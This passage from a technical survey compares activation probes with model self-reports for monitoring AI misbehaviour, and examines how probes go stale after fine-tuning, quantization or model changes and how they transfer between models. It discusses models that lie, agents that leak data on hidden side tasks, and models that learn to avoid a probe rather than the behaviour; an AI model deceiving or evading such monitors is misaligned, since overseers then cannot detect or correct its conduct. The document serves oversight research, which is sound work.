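Deception probes have the same blind spot. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, the probes missed the "fanatic", a model that believes its harmful behaviour is right. However, the probes were built from the model's own answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, so it is not surprising that they missed a model that sincerely describes itself as good. The paper replies that an unfair test would have missed the liar as well. Catching the liar shows that the probes can work, but it does not show that a probe trained on examples of harmful acts would also miss the fanatic.

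The harmful request differs because the harm starts with the user. An agent that openly writes the malware is not hiding anything, so it has nothing to report through `report_scheming()`. The company could ask the model whether the request is harmful, but the model would then be classifying the user's text rather than reporting on its own conduct.

The miss rates of the Gemini probes and the self-reporting agents therefore can't show which method is better. Finding out would require testing both on the same cases.

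### Asking GPT-4o and probing it

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, ran such a test on GPT-4o at OpenAI. They used four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and recognizing which of GPT-4o's own answers to factual questions were wrong. They compared four methods:

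- Asking: the model reads the text and a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and the score is how strongly it favours "Yes" over "No".
- Plain probe: a linear classifier reads the activations at the last token of the text.
- Prompted probe: the model reads the text and the question, and the classifier reads the activations just before the answer.
- Autoencoder probe: the classifier reads the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations, using the highest value of each feature anywhere in the text.

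Asking the model requires no labelled examples and was a strong baseline. The prompted probe was generally the best way to use a small number of examples, and with enough examples all three kinds of probe could outperform asking. Adding labelled examples to the question didn't help the model and made its answers worse on harassment and violence. Developers therefore have good reason to fit a probe if they have a large labelled dataset, but little choice except to ask the model if they have no labelled examples.

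The task with GPT-4o's own answers is the closest to a self-report, and it is also where all the probes beat asking by a wide margin. This suggests that a probe might catch some honest mistakes that the model would not report. But Tillman and Mossing kept only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all five tries or in none. A probe could do well by learning which kinds of question GPT-4o tends to get wrong, without detecting anything about the particular answer. That would still be useful for warning users about unreliable answers, but less useful for catching an agent that confuses two files.

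The comparison was also somewhat biased against asking the model. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the questions and did not let the model reason before it answered. They also had no version of GPT-4o trained to report on itself. They measured AUROC rather than recall at a fixed FPR. Their harassment test had only 373 harmless passages, so an FPR of 1% would have meant about four false alarms, too few to measure that rate precisely.

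### Asking and probing for lies

Studies of lie detection come closer to testing what models report about their own conduct, but their results conflict. In a study of honesty techniques, Wang and colleagues found that asking Claude models to classify their own statements worked better than probing, though they tried probes only on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.96 for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. With the settings closest to theirs, the probe on Haiku scored 0.70. Reading only the last token raised the score to 0.82. The average for asking was also 0.82, but the two numbers come from different tests.

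Wang and colleagues gave up on probes after poor early results, but they warn against reading too much into those results. They also found that a single autoencoder feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for correct multiple-choice answers, detected lies perfectly in the setting where Claude gives wrong answers to people who seem dangerous. The activations therefore contained the information in that case, and an ordinary truth probe may just have been a poor way to extract it. However, an operator would not usually know in advance which feature to use.

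EleutherAI, a research organization, published figures for both methods on the same data, from a lie-detection competition in July 2026. The models came from the Nemotron, Qwen and Gemma families and had 27 to 120 billion parameters. The competition used two datasets, called Iris and Notus. The organizers' baseline methods had these AUROCs:

| | Iris: Nemotron | Iris: Qwen | Iris: Gemma | Average over both datasets |
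|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model itself | 0.511 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.513 |
| Mean probe | 0.475 | 0.950 | 0.812 | 0.644 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.632 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.565 |
| Asking a separate model | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.758 |

Asking the model was no better than guessing. The probes worked extremely well on Qwen but were useless on Nemotron, and on Gemma the did-you-lie probe tended to score honest replies higher than lies. EleutherAI later tested five probes on a wider set of datasets, and each ranked cases in the wrong order on at least one. An operator can't fix this by reversing the score, because the same probe ranks other cases correctly.

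These results favour probes over asking, whereas those of Wang and colleagues favour asking. The wording of the question probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues got their best results by quoting the conversation back to the model as a transcript. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3.5 27B was also good at judging its own conversations when they appeared to come from another model, but Gemma and Nemotron were not. A poor result from asking "did you lie?" may therefore be due more to the question than to limits on what the model can report.

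Two other studies give less detailed comparisons. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Marks, Nanda et al., 2026) reports that a simple prompted classifier came close to the best achievable result on the false answers of censored Qwen3 models, and that probes gave comparable results at lower cost. But on Liars' Bench (Cooney et al., 2025), a collection of lies that models were prompted or trained to tell, both probes and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions performed near chance in many of its settings.

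### Do the two methods miss the same cases?

Running both the self-report and the probe is worthwhile only if they miss different cases. Suppose each catches 70 of 100 leaks. If they miss the same 30, the combination still catches only 70. If their misses are independent, it catches 91, and if they never miss the same leak, it catches all 100. Each monitor's recall is 70% in all three scenarios, so an operator also needs to know how many leaks the probe catches among those the self-report misses.

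Tillman and Mossing trained a classifier on both a probe's score and GPT-4o's own answer. The classifier did about as well as the better of the two alone. But the probe used activations from just before GPT-4o answered, so the two inputs were probably very similar. The tasks also gave GPT-4o no reason to conceal anything. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that hide leaks, which a probe might still detect.

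EleutherAI found a small benefit from combining monitors. Its main method, which used a separate model to check the transcript, had an average AUROC of 0.926. EleutherAI then added the suspect model's own assessment in every case, and a probe only when the transcript included tool use and the separate model found no claims to check. This raised the average to 0.945. The score rose in five of the six combinations of model and dataset but fell from 0.923 to 0.905 for Nemotron on Notus. Because EleutherAI made both additions together, the figures don't show how much the probe contributed.

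There is indirect evidence that a probe for harmful behaviour may use different information from a self-report. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. It found that harmful behaviour and the models' assessments of themselves lie along nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, and that a probe fitted to one predicted the other unreliably. This doesn't guarantee that the two monitors will miss different leaks, because if every leak scores high in both directions, both monitors will catch the same ones.

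There is also a theoretical reason to expect the two monitors to miss different cases. Tillman and Mossing point out that a monitoring question could prompt a model to cover up its earlier behaviour, especially if the monitor and the monitored model share weights. A plain probe doesn't use a question, so it can't prompt a cover-up this way. This advantage would be most useful against a model that recognizes its misbehaviour and has learned to deny it, but Cooney and colleagues found that probes became much less accurate on such models.

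### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published comparison of a model trained to report itself with a well-built probe on the same agent misbehaviour. The materials for one exist, and the experiment could work like this:

1. Run an open model as an agent in simulated office and coding tasks, with and without a hidden side task, and label every harmful tool call. Include many harmless runs in which the agent handles confidential files.
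2. Use these runs to train one copy of the model to call `report_scheming()`, and to fit a probe to the original model.
3. Fit another probe to the trained copy, because an operator who wanted both monitors would have to run them on the same model.
4. Train a text monitor on the same runs, to check whether the probe detects anything that the transcript doesn't reveal.
5. Test everything in new environments, with separate results for instructed leaks, harm that nobody asked for, honest mistakes and acceptable shortcuts.

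The comparison should count whole runs and use the same false positive rate for both methods. A tool call has no threshold to adjust, so the researchers would have to adjust the probe's. If the trained copy raised no false alarms in 1,000 harmless runs, the threshold would have to be above the probe's highest score on those runs.

Measuring the overlap in misses would require many successful attacks. If the self-reports missed 11% of 300 successful attacks, about the rate for GPT-4.1, only 33 would be left to test the probe on. If the probe caught half of them, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way. With 1,000 successful attacks, there would be 110 misses and the margin would fall to about 9 points.

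## What happens to a probe when its model is updated

Each probe described so far ran on the model it was fitted to. But companies often quantize or fine-tune their models, and self-report training is a form of fine-tuning. An existing probe is stale if it loses accuracy after such a change. A stale probe still returns a score for every request, so the company won't notice the problem unless it tests the probe again.

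### A rotation in two dimensions

Suppose a model has width 2. The first coordinate of an activation is 2 for a harmful request and −2 for a harmless one. The second is 3 for a technical request and −3 for any other. The probe's score is the first coordinate, and it raises an alarm when the score is above 0. An update then turns every activation (x, y) by an angle θ, so the first coordinate becomes

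x cos θ − y sin θ.

| Request | Score before | After a 30° turn | After a 60° turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, technical | 2 | 0.23 | −1.60 |
| Harmful, not technical | 2 | 3.23 | 3.60 |
| Harmless, technical | −2 | −3.23 | −3.60 |
| Harmless, not technical | −2 | −0.23 | 1.60 |

After a 30° turn, the probe still classifies all four requests correctly, though two of them only by a small margin. After a 60° turn, it misses the harmful technical request and flags a harmless one. As with the quarter turn, the model has lost no information, and a new probe with weights (0.5, 0.87) would give scores of 2, 2, −2 and −2 again.

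A rotation by the same angle does more harm when it brings into the probe's score something that varies a lot between requests, such as how technical they are. If the second coordinate had been 0.5 or −0.5 instead of 3 or −3, the old probe would still have classified all four requests correctly after the 60° turn.

### Fine-tuning does more damage than quantization

Duan measured how often this happens with two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. He fitted linear probes for four targets: harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts that a model should refuse. Each probe read one of six layers, at the last token of the prompt. He then applied 12 kinds of update to the models and ran the unchanged probes on the updated versions.

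He calls each combination of model, target, update, layer and random seed a cell. He planned 2,880 cells but completed only 2,520 because some quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available. He counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and an AUC below 0.70 as an operational failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
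| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapter kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, adapter merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in weights and not from how the company runs the adapter. QLoRA did the most damage, even though the 4-bit quantization it builds on did very little by itself. Duan suggests that quantization is mostly harmless because it is meant to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint.

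These rates are less precise than they look, because all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from four adapters for each of two models, measured with different probes and layers. Duan also trained the safety adapter from three different seeds and got similar results. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning often makes probes stale, but the 43% figure is only a rough guide to the risk from any particular fine-tune.

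The risk also depended on what the probe was meant to detect:

| Target | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% FPR | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Prompts to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

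Probes for personal information may have done worst partly because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove such information from text. But training a behaviour does not always damage the probe for it. The safety adapter changed how the models refuse requests, yet the refusal probes mostly kept working.

AUC can be misleading here. The high-stakes probes' median AUC fell by only 0.014, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. The recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% rate means one or two false alarms.

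All of these probes use activations from the prompt. In a smaller check of 12 cells, Duan also fitted probes to the model's replies, and their AUC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for the prompt probes. The larger drop matters for agents because a probe for leaks has to monitor what the agent does as well as what the user asks.

### Predicting which probes will fail

The big drops under QLoRA and LoRA occurred in largely the same combinations of target and layer. If those combinations are weak under most kinds of fine-tuning, a company should be able to predict which of its probes to worry about.

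Duan trained models to predict how much AUC each probe would lose, using information available before anyone tests the updated model. The inputs included the kind of update, the target, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes were in the original activations. The baseline was the average loss in similar cells, such as those with the same update and target.

He scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the losses are ranked in exactly the right order and 0 if the ranking is no better than random. For a family of updates missing from the training data, the predictor scored 0.72 and the best baseline 0.58. For a new model, the predictor scored 0.67 and the best baseline 0.64. A company with a new model would therefore do nearly as well by looking up average losses. However, the study included only two models, so the predictor had little data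 on how models differ.

The predictions can help a company decide what to test first. When 30% of the cells could be rechecked, choosing those with the highest predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did. Duan recommends using the predictor only to set priorities, because a probe with a low predicted risk can still fail.

### Repairing a probe without new labels

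Fine-tuning seems to move the information that a probe uses without destroying it. In 42 cells, the new probes that Duan fitted to the updated models regained a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, so he also tried a repair that doesn't.

The repair, called realignment, runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps the new activations onto the old ones. For each activation h of the new model, the old probe then reads Ah instead of h. In the two-dimensional example, A would rotate every activation back by 60°, and the old probe would give its original scores.

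Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. The probe did not need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in all of the other 111. Matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so applying an arbitrary matrix does not explain the improvement.

His criterion for repair was lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it regained at least half of the AUC it had lost, or if its AUC rose above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.60 and recovered to 0.71 would pass, although it had regained less than a third of its loss and would be a poor monitor. The repairs he reports in detail were much better. The probes for personal information recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861 (originally 0.855), and the probes for harmful prompts recovered to between 0.954 and 0.958 (originally 0.951).

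Training a model on a probe's own score can make that probe less reliable, because the model may learn to avoid the probe instead of the behaviour. But in a small experiment on toxicity, Wehner and Fritz (2025) found that newly fitted probes mostly recovered the signal (*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*).

### Probes that survive a new version

Tsatsos got a much more encouraging result. He fitted probes to four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and ran the probes unchanged on two successors of each model. These were the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

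He also measured how far the safety direction had rotated in each successor model. This direction runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

| Base model | Distilled: change in AUC | Distilled: angle | Instruction-tuned: change in AUC | Instruction-tuned: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
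| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The probes did about as well on the successors as on the base models. On OR-Bench, the second set of prompts, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The samples are small, with only 450 prompts in XSTest, the main dataset, and for one distilled model the data are compatible with a loss of up to 0.045.

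A new probe fitted to each successor would still have had an AUC 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the reused one, because the successors were easier to probe than the base models. Whether that gain justifies refitting depends on what new labels and tests cost.

Tsatsos's calculation suggests why a direction can turn by 30° with so little effect. It assumes that the harmful and harmless prompts form two round clouds of equal size. The old probe measures distance only along the old direction. If the line between the centres of the clouds turns by θ, the distance between them along the old direction is multiplied by cos θ, while the spread of each cloud stays the same. The probe therefore keeps cos θ of the separation, or about 87% for a 30° turn.

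To convert this into AUC, let d be the distance between the centres divided by the spread. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a newly fitted probe would have an AUC of 0.95. Then d/√2 is 1.645. After a 30° turn it becomes 1.645 × 0.866 = 1.42, and the AUC is 0.92. After a 60° turn it would be 0.82, and the AUC would fall to 0.79. An angle of 30° is therefore less serious than it sounds, even before considering how real activations differ from round clouds.

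On the distilled models, the reused probes kept 88–98% of the separation, more than the 82–86% predicted from the measured angles. Part of the rotation may have been into directions in which the prompts hardly vary, as in the version of the two-dimensional example with a second coordinate of 0.5. With only four distilled models, this finding is tentative. The angle was also a poor guide to which probes would lose accuracy, so a company should test the probe directly instead of measuring how far the direction has turned.

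### Why the two studies disagree

Duan found large drops in more than 40% of his fine-tuning cells, and Tsatsos found none. The amount of training can't explain this, because distillation on 800,000 examples involves much more training than a small adapter. The choice of layer doesn't seem to explain it either. Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe, but when he checked every layer with a simpler probe, the largest loss was 0.030.

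The target explains part of the difference, because the two studies mostly agree on the dataset they share, XSTest. Tsatsos trained his probes on it, and Duan used it for his refusal probes, which were his most stable. Duan's refusal probes had about 50 big drops in 630 cells. Even if all 50 were in fine-tuning cells, they would make up only 12% of the fine-tuning cells for refusal.

But XSTest probes are not always stable. Bakker and Louizos fitted them to two Qwen2.5 chat models, including the 7B model that Duan used, and then trained the models on only 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests. The probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.10 on average, whereas quantization alone reduced it by at most 0.036. The details of the fine-tuning must therefore matter as well as the target.

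The choice of tokens the probe reads is another likely cause. Duan's probes read only the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model begins its reply. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reply differently, so activations at this point are especially likely to change. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens and gave the models plain text without the chat format. This may have hidden some of the change that users of the instruction-tuned models would encounter.

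A third study, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), supports this explanation. Its probes average over all the tokens of the user's prompt. In 18 cases of public models and their successors, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. Eleven of the cases used WildGuardMix, the source of the harmful prompts on which Duan found big drops in 36% of cells. Shire and Kim also trained nine LoRA adapters of the same rank as Duan's, and none made the probe stale by his criteria.

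Their models and training data also differed from Duan's, and the comparison uses their best layer for each probe. AUROC fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers. Still, averaging over several tokens looks like a sensible precaution for a developer who wants a probe to keep working after the next update.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

A probe can keep its AUC and still become useless at the threshold the operator has set. A change of data alone can cause this. Tsatsos found that a threshold set on XSTest missed most of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench. A change of model can have a similar effect. At their default threshold, his probes flagged 38–68% of the harmless but alarming prompts on the distilled models, up from 29–42% on the base models, although AUC on the same prompts hardly changed.

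Shire and Kim measured this more systematically. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then used the same threshold on the new one. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 cases and fell by more than half in one other.

The FPR rose most, from 1.0% to 15.1%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, although AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. On the 999,900 harmless requests in the earlier example, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Recall rose from 40% to 79% because harmful prompts also scored higher.

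The opposite failure is harder to notice. When version 0.2 of Mistral's instruction-tuned model replaced version 0.1, AUROC again barely moved, from 0.978 to 0.973, but recall fell from 74% to 37%. The operator would see fewer alarms and might think fewer people were making harmful requests.

A strict threshold is sensitive to changes in the scores. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, AUROC stays the same, but the threshold is now only 1.33 standard deviations above the mean and flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. If instead the mean stays the same and the standard deviation grows by 20%, the threshold flags 2.6%.

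Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of harmless scores explain most of the change in a probe's false positive rate. In the second half of their study, they accounted for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 tests, and in 77% of the 22 tests where the rate had clearly changed.

Thresholds failed mostly when the old model was a base model. The false positive rate at least doubled in nine of those ten cases. In the eight cases where the old model had already been trained on instructions or conversations, it doubled once and fell by more than half once. A company replacing one chat model with another therefore probably faces a lower risk, though two failures in eight is still too many to ignore. Input format may explain part of the difference, because most of the base models and their successors received plain text, whereas the chat models received their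 usual format.

The false positive rate also depended on the purpose of the fine-tuning. After 25 steps of training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. Self-report training, like safety training, changes how a model treats misbehaviour, so a company that adds it to a model with an existing probe should check the probe's threshold afterwards.

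Duan's criteria would have missed every stale probe in the 18 cases because they use only AUC. A better check, which needs no new labels, is to run the harmless prompts that set the original threshold through the new model and count how many the probe now flags. Across the layers tested in the first half of the study, this caught 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others.

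A company can use the same prompts to reset the threshold. When Shire and Kim reset it using the new model's scores, the FPR returned to within 2% of its target on average in each of the nine cases they tested. This should work only if the company's stored prompts resemble its current traffic. Resetting the threshold also can't restore accuracy the probe has lost. In the Mistral case with 15.1% false alarms, recall after the reset was 35%, down from the original 40%.

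Realignment was less dependable for keeping the false positive rate (FPR) near its target. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the matrix A on 27 updates, including their own fine-tunes. A general linear map left the FPR more than a factor of 1.5 away from its target in all 27 updates, and a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations missed by that much in 13. All the realigned probes, including those that missed the target, passed a test based on Duan's AUC criteria, so a company that realigns a probe still needs to check its threshold.

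### Batch size and numerical precision

Activations can change even when the weights do not. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order affects the result because computers round intermediate results. For example, with three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

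*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether such differences affect probes. The study used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and the number formats float32, bfloat16 and float16. Khatri fitted 768 probes under one configuration and compared their classifications of the same examples under others.

For probes that read the prompt, the differences changed only 0.076% of verdicts, or about one in 1,300, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. When Khatri used float32 and varied only the batch size, none of the 201,960 verdicts changed.

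Probes that read the model's own output were less consistent, because rounding can change what the model writes. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference decides which one the model writes, and the rest of the text may then change too. With bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the 20th token in 25% of outputs. For probes reading that token, 12.9% of verdicts changed when the text had diverged, but only 0.15% when it had not. Most of the inconsistency therefore comes from the model producing different text, which a probe should score differently.

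The verdicts changed about equally in both directions, so most of the changes did not show up in overall accuracy. But Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, and he used smaller batches than a busy service would. He expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be affected more, because more of the cases that matter lie close to the threshold.

One configuration, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely because the model produced values too large for the format, and 80% of the stored activations were not valid numbers. A company should test for invalid activations before it changes the number format, since no probe can work on such data.

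These results also affect how a company investigates an alarm. Suppose a probe flags an agent's email to a supplier. If an investigator repeats the employee's request, the agent may write a different email and get a different score. The investigator should instead run the original email through the model again, under fixed settings, and have the probe score it.

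## Using a probe on a different model

Tsatsos found that a company can sometimes keep its old probe when it moves to a successor of its current model. Reusing a probe on a separately trained model is harder because that model has its own internal coordinates.

Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes did not transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models have the same width and depth. On multiple-choice questions, the moved probes averaged an AUROC of 0.480, compared with 0.966 for probes used on their own models. On unsafe replies, the moved probes averaged 0.497. Results for individual tasks ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, so the old weights seem to pick out an arbitrary direction in the new model, which is sometimes slightly useful and sometimes backwards.

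### Describing a text by its angles to other texts

Because the angles between examples tend to survive retraining, Bakker and Louizos build their probe on those angles. They choose a few hundred texts, called anchors, and run them through every model. They then describe any other text by the angles between its activation and the activations of the anchors. For two activations u and v, the angle is

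s(u, v) = arccos( (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles, known as its relative representation. The probe is an ordinary logistic regression that takes this list as its input instead of the activation itself.

The toy models of width 2 from earlier show why this helps. Model B behaves like model A, but its internal space is rotated by a quarter circle. Suppose a developer picks two anchors, which can be any two texts:

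| | Position in model A | Position in model B | Angle to anchor 1 | Angle to anchor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0° | 45° |
| Anchor 2 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 45° | 0° |
| Harmful request | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 18° | 27° |
| Harmless request | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 153° | 108° |

The angles are the same in both models. For the harmful request and anchor 1, the dot product u · v is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 in model A and −1 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3 in model B. The lengths are √10 and 1 in both, so the angle is arccos(3/√10), or about 18°. A probe that raises an alarm when the angle to anchor 1 is below 90° works on both models.

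The same holds for any rotation Q in any number of dimensions, because (uQ) · (vQ) = uQQᵀvᵀ = u · v and lengths do not change. The two models don't need the same width, since the number of angles depends only on the number of anchors.

Some differences between models do change the angles, however. Suppose a third model's activations match model A's except that the second coordinate is doubled. The harmless request is now at 135° to anchor 1 and 72° to anchor 2. The rule above still works, but a rule that raises an alarm when the angle to anchor 2 is below 90° would now flag the harmless request. Separately trained models may well differ in ways like this, so only experiments can show how well a probe transfers.

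### Combining all the layers

A probe that uses one layer needs a suitable layer in the new model, which may have a different number of layers. Bakker and Louizos avoid this choice by joining the activations from all layers into one long vector before they compute the angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. They do not rescale the layers first, so layers with larger activations influence the angles more. They also tried anchored probes that use a single layer at the same relative depth in both models, but these were not consistently better.

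To use an existing anchored probe on a new model, a company needs:

- access to the activations of every layer
- one run of the anchor texts through the new model, without labels, to store their activations
- the angles between each monitored text and the stored anchors
- labelled cases from the new model, if the company wants to verify that the probe works.

With 600 anchors and a vector of 131,072 numbers, computing the angles takes about 79 million multiplications per token, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe on one layer. The angles still add only about 1% to the computation that a model with 8 billion parameters does per token.

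More anchors do not reliably help. On a large set of knowledge questions, probes moved between models had an average AUROC of 0.768 with 300 anchors and 0.747 with 1,000.

Another test suggests that the models arrange the anchors in similar ways. Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which in the second model, then tried to match the two sets of 600 using only the distances between anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% expected from random matching. Probes that used this matching had an average AUROC of 0.790, not far below the 0.832 they reached with the correct matching.

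### Results on six models

The main experiments used six chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Two tasks used multiple-choice questions, and the probe had to predict either the option the model was about to choose or the correct option. For the safety task, each model replied to prompts from BeaverTails, a curated collection, and Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations. Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and the probe had to predict that label from the model's activations as the model wrote the reply. A separate group of four models solved maths problems, and the probe had to predict from the first 128 tokens whether the solution would be correct.

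For each new model, Bakker and Louizos chose which old model's probe to use by testing the candidates on the other old models. This step, which they call calibration, needs labels from the old models but none from the new one. The results, as AUROC, were:

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, moved | Share of performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option the model will choose | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99% |
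| Correct option | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.896 | 91% |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| Correct maths solution | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The last column measures performance above chance:

(AUROC of the moved probe − 0.5) / (AUROC on the same model − 0.5).

On BeaverTails, moved probes keep 81% of their performance (0.364/0.449). Bakker and Louizos say the average is at least 85%, which is true of the two safety datasets together but not of BeaverTails alone.

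Using angles lowers accuracy only slightly on the same model, and raises it on the maths task. The moved maths probe used no labels from the new model, yet it did as well as an ordinary probe fitted directly to that model. This is impressive because the two models write different solutions and make different mistakes.

The multiple-choice results are less impressive than they look. As expected, activations just before an answer show which answer is coming. The models also chose the correct option on 96% of the two-option science questions, so a probe could find the correct option on most of them just by detecting the model's choice.

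This would explain the clearest failure on these tasks. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, and Llama-3.2-3B answered only 56% of the two-option version correctly. Probes moved to it from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.464, although a probe fitted to Llama-3.2-3B did well. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between the model's accuracy and the success of the moved probes was 0.976. Bakker and Louizos conclude that transfer to weak models is less reliable. Another possibility is that the moved probes had mostly learned to detect the model's choice, which is a poor guide to the truth when the model is often wrong.

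### From 1 billion parameters to 70 billion

A company could save a lot of computing if it could develop a probe on a small model and use it on a large one. Bakker and Louizos tested this on knowledge questions with three Llama models. The rows show where they fitted the probe, and the columns show where they ran it:

| Fitted to | Run on 1B | Run on 8B | Run on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
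| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe fitted on the smallest model did almost as well on the largest model as a probe fitted on the largest model itself, and much better than it did on the smallest. Probes transferred in the opposite direction did no better than chance.

The task was again to find the correct option. If the 1B probe had learned to detect which option a model favours, it would do badly on a 1B model that often favours the wrong one and very well on a 70B model that is usually right. The result is therefore weaker evidence for safety probes than it first appears. A small model may also produce too few examples of sophisticated misbehaviour, such as hiding a leaked price list, to train a probe on.

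### Models from other families

The company's next model may come from a developer whose models had no part in choosing the probe. To test this, Bakker and Louizos fixed their probes and then ran them on OLMo-3-7B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B. Finding the correct option still worked, with average AUROCs of 0.902 to 0.944. Detecting unsafe replies was much less reliable:

| New model | Dataset | Probe fitted to the new model | Moved probe | Unsafe replies |
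|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | BeaverTails | 0.951 | 0.792 ± 0.030 | 1.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Toxic-chat | 0.896 | 0.876 ± 0.014 | 9.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | BeaverTails | 0.856 | 0.630 ± 0.075 | 4.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Toxic-chat | 0.869 | 0.726 ± 0.114 | 11.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | BeaverTails | 0.852 | 0.575 ± 0.126 | 1.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Toxic-chat | 0.731 | 0.669 ± 0.038 | 10.3% |

The ± figures are standard errors over three repetitions. The low score for GPT-OSS-20B on BeaverTails is especially uncertain because only about three of the 200 replies in each test set were unsafe. If one of those three moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC would fall by a third. One of the OLMo test sets contained no unsafe replies, so it has no AUROC.

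The scarcity of unsafe replies does not explain all of the loss. Toxic-chat gave about 20 unsafe replies per test set, and the moved probes still did much worse on Gemma than a probe fitted on Gemma itself. A company in this position would not know whether its new model was more like OLMo, where the Toxic-chat probe lost almost no performance, or more like Gemma.

On the maths task, the moved probe failed on GPT-OSS-20B. Its AUROC was 0.524, almost the same as guessing, while a probe fitted to that model reached 0.787. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but in an arrangement the moved probe could not use. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Bakker and Louizos suggest that this may have contributed, but the model differs from the others in many other ways.

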